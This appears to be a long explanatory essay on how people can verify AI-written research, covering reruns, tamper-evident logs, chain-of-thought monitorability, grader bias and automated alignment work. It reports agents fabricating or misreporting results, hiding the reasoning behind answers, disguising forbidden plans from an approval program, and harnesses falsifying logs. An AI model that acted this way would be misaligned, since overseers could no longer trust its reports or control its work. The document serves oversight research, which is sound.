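AI agents can do much of the rerunning. In *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026), researchers used an AI coding agent to reproduce three kinds of study for about $34 in fees, and estimated that the agent cut their own effort by a factor of four to six. They judged success by whether the original conclusions held, because a faithful rerun on different hardware can give different numbers. An agent in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) reproduced 77 per cent of 2,190 claims from 20 papers. Problems with the data caused about 60 per cent of the 420 failures, and the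 agent's errors caused 11 per cent. A failed rerun is therefore weak evidence against a paper until someone has found the cause.

A successful rerun can mislead too. *PRBench* (2026), which tests agents on reproducing physics papers, found that the agents sometimes output plausible numbers they had never computed. An agent that has read a paper can also copy its result. Whoever runs the check can prevent copying by hiding the published numbers from the agent and comparing them with its output afterwards.

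### Repeating an experiment

Rerunning the gull team's code can't show whether the birds are declining, because it uses the same photographs. Another team would have to set up its own cameras and count again, which would cost about as much as the first survey. In machine learning, researchers can often repeat an experiment with a new seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices. Suppose an AI system trains a model with five seeds, gets accuracies of 70, 71, 72, 73 and 79 per cent, and reports only the 79. A rerun with the published seed would give 79 again, but new seeds would probably give something closer to 72.

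A repetition is also less decisive than a proof check by a kernel. Suppose half of an AI system's claims are true, and a repetition succeeds for 80 per cent of the true ones and 5 per cent of the false ones. A claim then has a 94 per cent chance of being true if the repetition succeeds, and a 17 per cent chance if it fails.

Repeating a study faithfully can also repeat its mistakes. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) discusses studies that use language models in place of human subjects. Replication audits of such studies found effects in the right direction but systematically too large. Another researcher who questioned the same models would probably find the same inflated effects, and would have to question real people to discover the problem.

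### How AI-written papers fare

The best evidence so far comes from computer science, where checkers can inspect the code. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three AI agents write 39 papers each, then compared every paper with the code and output behind it. Reported results or settings did not match the code or output in 5 per cent of Codex's papers, 31 per cent of Claude Code's and 77 per cent of Kimi Code's. Kimi Code sometimes invented results or reported comparisons it never ran. Developers have since replaced the models behind all three agents, so these rates may be out of date, but the differences are a good reason not to judge one AI system's papers by another's record.

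The papers looked much better when only their text was reviewed. On that basis, an automated reviewer gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, slightly above the 5.42 it gave typical human submissions to a leading conference. Claude Code's average fell by 0.85 when AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs. A paper can also match its code and still have weak evidence. Codex had the fewest mismatches, but 41 per cent of its papers rested on experiments that Zhang and colleagues considered too small, such as a test on a single dataset.

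Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperDoctor*, went further and had an AI agent rerun experiments from 40 papers. Ten were AI-written, and ten were papers that ICML, a major machine-learning conference, had singled out for presentation:

| | AI-written papers | ICML papers |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns planned | 86 | 167 |
| Reruns that started | 18 | 132 |
| Reruns that matched the paper | 13 | 19 |
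| Matches among reruns that started | 72% | 14% |
| Matches among reruns planned | 15% | 11% |

Among the reruns that started, the AI-written papers looked far more reliable, but four-fifths of the AI papers' reruns never started, some because the data were restricted and others because they duplicated another blocked rerun. Match rates also varied with the kind of experiment. Across all 40 papers, 11 per cent of reruns that involved training a model matched, compared with 49 per cent of reruns of statistical analyses. These figures therefore don't show which group's results are more often right, but they do show that an outsider could confirm few of the chosen results in either group. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, likewise complain that machine-learning results are hard to reproduce and that authors often don't supply code.

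### The verification gap

Ding and colleagues think the field has become better at producing research than at letting people verify it, and call the difference a "verification gap". They examined the published material on 24 systems that automate parts of research. Developers had released code for 83 per cent of the systems, but had released seeds or a record of what the system did in a run for only 38 per cent. Without these, an outsider can run the system but can't reproduce the run that led to a particular result.

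One person did most of the survey's classification, and nobody tested whether the released code worked. A second person classified ten of the systems from abstracts alone, and the two agreed 90 per cent of the time about what developers had released but only half the time about how autonomous a system was. The survey's comparison between code and run records is therefore more reliable than its claims about autonomy.

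Many developers rely on human review, but Ding and colleagues argue that nobody checks the reviewers. An approval doesn't show whether the reviewer was careful. A laboratory could find out by adding some papers with known errors to those being reviewed.

Reviewers also need access to the part of the work where the errors are. Ding and colleagues describe an experiment in which people gave feedback to a coding agent but saw only what its program displayed. The agent never fully completed the task, because the faults were in code they couldn't see. Their feedback began to work once they could see the code.

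### Judgements of texts and reports of nothing

A verdict that a conversation is deceptive can't be checked against a known answer unless people supply one, and people disagree. Agreement between two readers is also easy to overrate. If each flags 10 of 100 conversations at random, they will agree on about 82, nearly all of which neither flagged. A better measure is the number of conversations both flagged, which would be about one by chance.

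AI checkers add errors of their own. According to Ding and colleagues, a strong AI judge matches human preferences about 80 per cent of the time, but AI judges tend to give higher scores to text they recognise as their own. In the *PaperDoctor* study, an AI system made 1,299 criticisms of 30 draft papers, and the papers' authors accepted 71 per cent of them as real problems. They accepted a slightly smaller share, 67 per cent, of the criticisms the system had marked as definite errors. Authors may reject fair criticism, but the system's confidence did not help predict which criticisms they would accept.

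When a grader reports that it found no faults, a laboratory can test that report by rereading a random sample of the material and by hiding known faults in it. If the grader catches 19 of 20 planted deceptions, its failure to find others is informative, but not if it catches only four. Planted faults test only for the kinds of fault that somebody thought to include.

| Claim | Check available | Cost | What readers still take on trust |
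|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Run a proof checker against a statement someone else wrote | Little computing, but expert time to write or read the statement | The logic, the checker, and the statement with its definitions |
| Calculation | Rerun the code on the same data | From tens of dollars to the full cost of training a model | That the data are genuine and the code computes what the paper describes |
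| Experimental result | Repeat the experiment with new data | Often about as much as the original | The people who repeat it, and that their instruments don't share the original's bias |
| Judgement of a text | Have people grade a sample without seeing the AI's verdicts | Reading time for every text | The readers' judgement and the definition they apply |
| Report that nothing was found | Reread a random sample and plant known faults | Reading time, which rises steeply as the tolerated error falls | That the search covered the right places and the planted faults resemble real ones |

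### Where the trust goes

Someone who believes a theorem because Lean's kernel accepted the proof is trusting the kernel's developers instead of the proof's author. That trust is better placed because the developers wrote the kernel before this proof existed and had no stake in it. Other people use the same kernel for unrelated work, so they have many chances to discover a fault, and anyone can compare its results with those of separately written checkers. One investigation of the kernel also benefits everyone who uses it, whereas a reader would have to examine each author individually.

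The gain is smaller further down the table. Someone who believes an experimental result because another team repeated it depends on that team's honesty and competence, much as they would have depended on the first team's. But the result would mislead them only if both teams went wrong in the same direction. If an AI agent repeated the experiment, the reader also needs evidence about that agent, which someone has to produce.

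No check establishes that the producer answered the right question. Ding and colleagues describe agents that validate an easier target than the one they were given, for example by running an experiment on part of the data and reporting it as complete. Similarly, an agent might prove an inequality only for non-negative numbers when the task also covered negative ones. In both cases, someone other than the agent has to set the target beforehand. For an experiment, that includes the data, the measure and what counts as success.

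Readers who can check a result still depend on the person who chose what to check. A mathematician who chooses a theorem can usually see that a statement about non-negative numbers leaves out the negative ones. A laboratory that tests a model for deception has no complete list of the ways a model can deceive. It may test only whether the model lies about saving files, have people confirm every grade, and release a model that lies about something else.

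## What records of the work can prove

A record of the work, called an audit trail, might reveal analyses that an AI system tried but didn't report, which rerunning its published code won't do. Whether it does depends on who wrote the record and what they could have left out.

### What a good record contains

Someone who wasn't there should be able to find out from the record what produced each result. For the report of 12 deceptive conversations in 1,000, the record would include:

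- the exact instructions to the grader, and the version of the model behind it
- the transcripts, and the code that sent them to the grader and counted the flags
- the output of every grading run, including runs the laboratory discarded
- every human intervention, such as an employee overruling a grade or stopping a run early.

Discarded runs matter because chance alone can make one run look good. If identical training runs vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of 20 will on average score about 1.9 points above the mean. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from InnovationEval, a test of AI research agents. The agents made many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Without the out-of-scope selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.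 The agents' transcripts showed what they had done, so an evaluator could read them to find what the papers left out.

### How a log reveals later changes

A laboratory that dislikes its record could edit it before anyone asks to see it. A good defence against this uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data. In practice, any change to the data gives a different fingerprint. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces this defence to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

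*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a typical log. Each row contains a sequence number, the hash of the previous row, and its own hash, which the program computes from the other two and the row's contents. Suppose an employee changes row 500 from "deceptive" to "honest". The row's hash no longer fits its contents. If he recomputes the hash, it no longer matches the copy in row 501, so he has to update that row and every row after it. With enough access he can do this, and the log will look intact. But its final hash will have changed, so an outsider who kept the original final hash can detect the rewrite.

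A laboratory can also use a secret key to compute the hashes, so that nobody without the key can produce valid ones. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested such a log by changing, deleting, reordering and forging entries, and its check detected all 500 alterations. That is reassuring about outsiders and employees who don't have the key, but the laboratory itself usually has it and could produce valid hashes for altered entries. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the more general point that if the operator runs the log, readers still have to trust the operator.

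### What an intact log leaves open

Suppose a laboratory runs its grader five times with slightly different instructions and gets 40, 31, 25, 19 and 12 flags. It logs only the fifth run and gives the final hash to an outsider that same evening. Nobody alters the log afterwards, so it passes every check. An honest laboratory that ran the grader once and got 12 flags could have the same log, and a reader who has only the log can't tell the two apart.

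*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that if the people under audit could have left out a violation without changing anyone else's records, no sound method can establish from the records that there was no violation. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because they protect only existing entries. Financial auditors likewise distinguish occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event was recorded).

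A log can also be false from the start. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied harnesses, the programs that run AI agents and write their logs. The researchers gave one harness a hash chain and made it falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

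Records can be wrong by accident. Dai and colleagues found that an unmodified, widely used harness saved incomplete records in 19 of 28 runs, leaving out some of the model's requests to use tools. The records looked orderly, and the researchers found the gaps only because they had kept a separate record.

Even a complete and accurate log doesn't show that the grading was sound. It can prove that the grader returned "honest" for conversation 413, but someone has to read the transcript preserved in the log to find out whether that grade was right.

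### A second record

Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a separate one. Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each and asked AI systems and people whether anyone had tampered with them. One AI system noticed 49 per cent of the alterations and wrongly suspected 5 per cent of the untouched records. Another noticed 85 per cent but wrongly suspected 42 per cent of the untouched records. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, noticed 37 per cent of the alterations.

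The researchers did much better when they kept a second log, outside the harness, of the harness's exchanges with the model and its actions on the computer. In a test whose rules they had fixed beforehand, comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records. They also audited 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

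Whoever keeps the second log must be honest too. Dai and colleagues checked theirs against the model provider's copies of 708 exchanges, which matched exactly. A similar check might be possible for the laboratory with the five grading runs. If its log contains 1,000 gradings and the model provider has a record of 5,000 requests, the laboratory must explain the other 4,000. But if the laboratory runs the model on its own computers, there may be no outside count.

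Zhao recommends defining the claim before anyone looks at the records. The laboratory should state which rule it claims to have followed, which actions and dates the claim covers, who writes each record, and what would determine whether the claim is true. An auditor can test "We graded each transcript once in March and reported every grade", but not "our evaluation was rigorous". One extra run in March would refute the first claim. To support it, the auditor needs a record that would have shown any extra run. If that record is missing, Zhao calls the claim "undecidable", which is fairer than assuming either honesty or guilt.

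### Laboratory notebooks

Human scientists also write the records that others use to judge them. A bound notebook with numbered, dated pages makes it hard to insert an experiment later, much as a hash chain does. A colleague may countersign a page, but can usually vouch only that it existed that day. A researcher can still invent a measurement and record it under the correct date.

A lab notebook is more convincing when it agrees with other evidence, such as samples in the freezer, files on a shared instrument, invoices for chemicals, and accounts from colleagues who saw the experiment. Someone who invents an experiment has to fake this evidence too or hope that nobody checks it. An AI agent's work may leave no comparable evidence outside its own log unless somebody arranges a separate record.

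AI agents can keep more detailed records than people, though, because software can save every command as it runs, while people often write up their notes afterwards and leave things out. A second log also costs little to store, since the one Dai and colleagues kept had to hold only slightly more data than the records it checked.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

A complete record doesn't help much if the paper misreports it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied how often this happens, using papers from the public benchmark *Into the Unknown*. Nine AI agents each tried to write a follow-up to each of 15 recent scientific papers, producing 135 submissions with their code, logs and result files. An AI judge had passed only 21 of them for research integrity.

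Most of the failures were mismatches between the paper and the work. Of the judge's checks on whether the paper described the code correctly, 52 per cent failed, compared with only 1 per cent of its checks for results written directly into the code. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320. Another claimed ten random seeds, but the agent had used nine.

The researchers then examined 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors, and traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the right result. The other 53 had no proper support: 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and six did not appear in the files. The sample deliberately included many numbers that a program had already matched to a source. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimated that 81 per cent of unsupported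 numbers came from the wrong source. Their weighted figures suggest that roughly 23 to 31 per cent of all the numbers were unsupported.

Some papers reported a standard deviation as an average, or the result of a single run as the average of several. One listed the baseline's score as the proposed method's. Another reported a "multiplier" of 1.57, but the only match in the records was a line showing that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

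An obvious way to check a paper is to search the agent's files for each number in it. This check accepted 87 to 95 per cent of the unsupported numbers, because most of them were in the files. Large result files also contain so many numbers that a wrong one will often match by chance. If a file holds 2,000 results spread evenly between 0 and 1 and rounded to three decimals, any particular value has about an 86 per cent chance of appearing in it. When the researchers replaced numbers with wrong ones, 88 per cent still matched a number in the files.

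One program looks for a paper's numbers in the files and also compares the words around each number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. One paper gave an entropy of 0.8749 bits, and the files contained 0.87487 under a label for that entropy, so the program certified it. Another paper gave a result of 0.1000, which occurred 24 times in the files, but the program did not certify it because the best match was a setting rather than a result. Of the 85 numbers the program certified, 78 were correctly sourced.

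However, the program certified only about a quarter of the numbers, and most of the rest also had the right source. A reader who treated the uncertified numbers as false would reject a lot of sound work. An AI model given the same evidence accepted nearly all the correctly sourced numbers, but also 19 of the 47 from the wrong source. It is safer to use both methods and have people check the numbers that remain in doubt.

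These rates come from one benchmark, and the two people who labelled the numbers were members of the research team. The verdicts on whole papers also depended on the judge. The first AI judge passed six of 30 papers, and a second passed 12 of the same 30. Human authors misreport numbers too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a check of about 250,000 p-values in psychology, which found at least one inconsistency in about half the papers. For AI agents, they propose having software insert results into the paper directly from labelled files. This would prevent many copying mistakes, but the experiment behind a correctly copied number could still be flawed.

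### What a chain of thought is evidence of

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Logs can show that a model produced this text, but not that the reasoning in it led to the answer. The text may therefore not explain the rest of the record, even though it appears to.

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately reflects what produced the answer. Researchers often test this by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) uses this test. Another method, which Lanham and colleagues used in 2023, is to alter the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't,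 the answer probably didn't depend on the part they altered.

In 2025 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*. The rates were lower for potentially harmful prompts and for harder questions. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* notes that the models didn't need to write out their reasoning to do these tasks. A chain of thought may reveal more when the model can't reach the answer without it.

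If a grader's chain of thought rarely mentions the shortcuts it takes, the absence of a mention is weak evidence that it took none. Suppose a grader takes a shortcut in 10 per cent of conversations, and its chain of thought mentions the shortcut in a quarter of those cases and never mentions one that wasn't taken. When the chain of thought mentions no shortcut, the chance that the grader took one falls only from 10 per cent to 7.7 per cent. If the chain of thought mentioned nine shortcuts in ten, the chance would fall to about 1 per cent. At either rate, the laboratory has good reason to reread a conversation when the chain of thought mentions a shortcut.

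Both of those models are now old, and researchers disagree about how well the test works on newer ones. Later Anthropic reports said that hint tests no longer worked because the company's models had stopped using the hints. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputes this. The answer may depend on the test's design, since *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that faithfulness varies with where and how the model receives the hint.

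*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined cases in which models had set aside their assigned task. GPT-4o's reasoning usually discussed the document's structure and never mentioned that the model had set the task aside. Claude Sonnet's reasoning often read like a responsible safety assessment, and a reader who had not seen the original instruction would have noticed nothing wrong. A chain of thought is therefore much less useful without the prompt that led to it.

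Developers often care less about whether a chain of thought is completely faithful than about whether it reveals misbehaviour, a property they call monitorability. A grader's reasoning could leave out many influences on its verdict and still be monitorable if it reliably showed when the grader had skipped half a transcript. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in that its chain of thought was less likely to contain incriminating information.

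OpenAI based its strongest warnings largely on tests in which it had told Astra to evade monitoring. But the standard evaluations also showed a decrease in monitorability, according to the system card (OpenAI's detailed safety report) quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. OpenAI also reported that Astra was better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, if the flags depended partly on what the chains of thought revealed, some of the fall could reflect lower monitorability rather than better behaviour.

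OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' concern that companies will adopt designs whose reasoning steps people can't read at all. One of these experts, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry-wide standard. If companies do adopt such designs, future records could contain more detail about what AI systems did but less about why they did it.

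### Reasons a reader can test

A laboratory could ask its AI agent to record the reasons for each important decision, but Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, explains why this may not be enough. He calls language cybernetic when it is meant to get something done, as in "pass the salt", and epistemic when it is meant to help someone understand. An agent's explanation can look epistemic but serve only to get a supervisor's approval. Lumbroso cites an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

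One proposal is that every important decision should come with the condition under which it would have gone the other way. Suppose an agent drops 200 photographs from a gull survey and writes that it removed low-quality images. An ecologist reviewing the work can approve this but can't do much to check it. If the agent instead writes that the camera had slipped, and that it would have kept any photograph showing the whole nesting ledge, she can open the dropped photographs and look for the ledge.

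Lumbroso's format for recording a decision has five parts: the options, the recommendation, the reasons for it, the agent's confidence, and what would change the recommendation. People and agents easily get the last part wrong. In an audit of his own projects, all ten entries for that part said what would be lost by changing course, not what would justify changing it. An entry such as "If this is wrong, we lose a week" doesn't help the ecologist decide whether the recommendation is wrong.

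He also proposes a test of whether the recorded reasons predict what the agent does. Someone who took no part in the work reads the record and predicts how a change to the task would affect the decision. The same version of the model then does the task in two fresh sessions, one with the change and one without. In the gull survey, the change might be that the whole ledge is visible in the 200 photographs. If the agent still drops the photographs, the stated condition may not have affected its decision. Missing context or a model that answers differently each time could also explain the result, so a failed prediction is a reason to investigate.

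This test avoids part of the problem with chains of thought, because the reader doesn't need to know what went on inside the model. Nobody can rerun a human ecologist's decision this way, since she would remember making it the first time. But Lumbroso has not yet run the test on any real record, so nobody knows how often recorded reasons would pass. A successful prediction also wouldn't show that the decision was right. The agent might drop every photograph that doesn't show the whole ledge, as it said it would, and so remove most of the pictures of the rare gull.

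## AI-written alignment research, evaluations and safety arguments

If an AI agent drops the wrong photographs from a gull survey, somebody may notice when the next survey gives a different result. Mistakes in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, can take longer to discover and do more harm. A laboratory may release a model because AI-written research suggests that it is safe, and discover the error only after the model causes harm. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that this could happen even if the AI agents doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems.

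### What makes alignment work hard to check

A laboratory can't directly test whether a model would do serious harm if it had the chance, because it can't safely give the model that chance. It has to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, measurements of the model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much this evidence shows about the model's behaviour in real use. Bowkis and colleagues call such judgements "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people tend to misjudge in consistent ways.

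Scientists have always had to make judgements like these. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Their mistake hurt nobody and they could correct it later, but a laboratory that is wrong about a model may not get a safe second attempt.

Much alignment work also ends in a report that the tester found no faults. Such a report is hard to check, even by planting faults to see whether the tester finds them. A more capable model has more ways to misbehave, so the faults people planted to test last year's grader may not resemble the faults in this year's model.

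An AI that evaluates other AIs may also have the faults it is looking for. This risk doesn't arise when a model classifies something unlike itself, such as birds. But if training has led a language model to treat convenient half-truths as acceptable, it may both tell them and fail to mark them as deception when it grades another model.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to find than human ones, partly because developers train models on human approval. Suppose a system's papers contain 100 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and training on reviewers' approval removes 90 of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. The total falls from 120 to 30, but the subtle share rises from a sixth to two-thirds. Reviewers who catch only obvious errors will find far fewer and may check less carefully, although they still miss the same 20.

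In this example, training has not made the papers worse, but it would if the system learned to replace obvious errors with subtle ones. Bowkis and colleagues think this could happen but do not demonstrate it. They cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29 per cent of samples, but accept that people can currently catch many such errors fairly easily.

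### Ten alignment failures with a score

Some alignment failures already have public tests, and AI agents have done well on these. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten such failures: sycophancy, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, power seeking, concealing uncertainty, jailbreaks (complying with disguised harmful requests), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data a model is processing), and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of a goal instead of pursuing the goal).

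For each failure, the researchers chose a small open model that showed it. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a way to train the model, and described it in a short paper before seeing any score. It then trained the model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate program for scoring.

The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. On each of three to five benchmarks, Chen and colleagues computed

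closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the model's score before the agent trained it and 1 is a perfect score. A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. They combined the fractions with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven progress. Closing 64 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 1 per cent on another gives an ordinary average of about 33 per cent but a geometric mean of only 8 per cent. A method that made no progress on one of the benchmarks scored zero overall.

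Chen and colleagues made it harder for agents to score well without improving the model. They hid the benchmarks' test questions from the agents and, for each failure, withheld one additional benchmark entirely. They disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They also tested the best methods with Petri, an auditing tool in which an AI auditor invents scenarios to provoke the failure and an AI judge scores the worst behaviour.

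For all ten failures, the top-ranked method outperformed the original model on the hidden benchmark. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they improved the Petri scores in almost every case.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours of work on average. But the researchers couldn't see how their ideas scored and try again. The agents' winning method was also the best of about 150, so luck probably inflated its score. On three of the seven, no human proposal both passed the capability check and scored above zero, though one round of feedback might have changed that. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

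Thirty new runs that started from the human ideas did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

The capability check was fairly loose. For all ten failures, the trained models became worse at following instructions, and for five of the failures the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. With only 200 test prompts, the check could not reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

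A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to get a forbidden plan past the program that approved methods by disguising it. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the count includes only cheating that another Claude model recognised. Claude models also did the research, approved the code and ran the Petri audits, so a weakness they share could affect a method, its review and its audit at once, though not the scoring on benchmarks that use a fixed rule.

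People kept the part of the work they could answer for, choosing the failures and the benchmarks themselves. Before accepting a benchmark, they read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses to confirm that it tested the right behaviour. Someone who has done this can explain what a higher score means without understanding why the agents' method works. This is close to what Peters asks of the people responsible for an opaque system.

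In an early test closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. This time the agent was working to raise the Petri score itself, so the score is weaker evidence than in the main experiment.

### Two research questions without a score

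Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment using the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One paper was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model for tables is working from. For each question, an agent running Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing time for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for the conference.

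They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, found the experiments bizarre and thought the agent had chosen what to report after seeing the results. It had picked the personality traits by hand, used little training data, and measured the traits in a way that might have been circular. Viet Nguyen objected that the other agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no signal of that kind could work. He called this "proof by example". Both reviewers thought the papers built mainly on earlier work and found them very hard to read.

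The agents' logs help explain these faults. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on one approach after five. The other agent gave up on six approaches within fourteen hours and then argued that the detector it had been asked to design couldn't exist. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same weaknesses during the work, but the agents added caveats instead of designing better experiments. The AI reviews don't show that AI systems can recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done as well.

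Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in the final papers. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught each case. So the papers failed because of poor judgement rather than the dishonesty that accountability is supposed to prevent in human authors. The reviewers could tell because they had spent months on the same questions, which few readers of an AI-written paper have done.

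Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers had also already answered the questions in their own way, and some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar faults, so the result probably doesn't depend on one company's model, but developers have since released stronger models.

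The use of a score wasn't the only difference between the two experiments. Chen and colleagues' agents had about 150 scored attempts per failure and only had to improve a small model, whereas Kirgis and colleagues' agents had one paper each and had to meet a conference's standard. Still, the results fit the concern about fuzzy tasks. Opus 4.8 was good at finding improvements once people had defined improvement, but bad at judging when a question was settled. Chen and colleagues say their method can't handle some failures, including unknown and rare ones, because there is no benchmark for the agents to work on. A laboratory that relied on such agents might therefore make the fastest progress on the failures it already understands best.

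### Graders that favour their relatives

When no fixed rule can score an answer, laboratories often have a language model grade it. These graders tend to favour their own answers and those of related models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas. When an answer failed a criterion, some graders were more than 50 per cent more likely to mark it as passing if it was their own. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points, though two Llama models were harder on their own answers than on those of unrelated models.

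A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that much of the self-preference of stronger models matched objectively better answers. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) note that a grader may choose its own wrong answer because it can't do the task. After they corrected for this, only 51 per cent of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant, though these made up about 90 per cent of the measured self-preference.

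*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separates bias from quality by giving the same answers to different graders, using four families of open models. Qwen models' answers got 62 per cent support from a Qwen grader and 54 per cent from the other graders. Graders from all four families favoured answers from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The models were old by 2026, so the size of the effect may have changed. A worse fault was that swapping the order of the two answers changed the graders' choice of winner in 55 per cent of comparisons.

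Hiding who wrote an answer does little to reduce graders' bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, it removed only about 8 per cent of the bias. Awuni and colleagues' results suggest this is because graders favour text they find easy to predict, and text from a related model is easier to predict whether or not it is labelled.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* also reports that harmful self-preference persists when the grader is itself bad at the task. If the same holds for alignment, a model that often deceives could be an especially poor judge of its own deceptions.

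Developers also use AI graders to measure how well AI systems do AI research. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic, in a post about AI systems helping to build their successors, cited as evidence Claude's rising success rate in open-ended programming sessions, as judged by a language model. If the judge was also a Claude model, bias toward Claude's outputs might affect the trend. A constant bias would raise every score by about the same amount and leave the trend intact. But if newer Claude models write in a way more familiar to the judge, growing bias could look like progress. Having people regrade a random sample from each period, without knowing which model did the work, would show how much of the rise is real.

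### What a second grader adds

A laboratory might try to make up for one grader's faults by adding another. Suppose it has 200 conversations that people have confirmed to be deceptive, and each of two graders misses 10 per cent of them. The share that both miss is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If the two graders' errors are independent, both will miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of the deceptions, or 2 of the 200 conversations. But if the second grader misses half of what the first missed, both will miss 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 per cent, or 10 conversations. A third grader that missed half of those 10 would leave 5 undetected. If all three graders' errors were independent, about one deception in 1,000 would get past all of them.

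Testing the graders separately can't distinguish these cases, because each misses 20 of the 200 conversations either way. The laboratory has to give both graders the same known deceptions and count how many neither catches.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, close to the 0.44 in the example where both graders miss 5 per cent.

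Kohli converts the correlation into a number of independent votes with the formula k / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of graders and r is their average correlation. His nine models, with an average correlation of 0.39, are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models at that correlation could not raise the number above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong about 9 per cent of the time.

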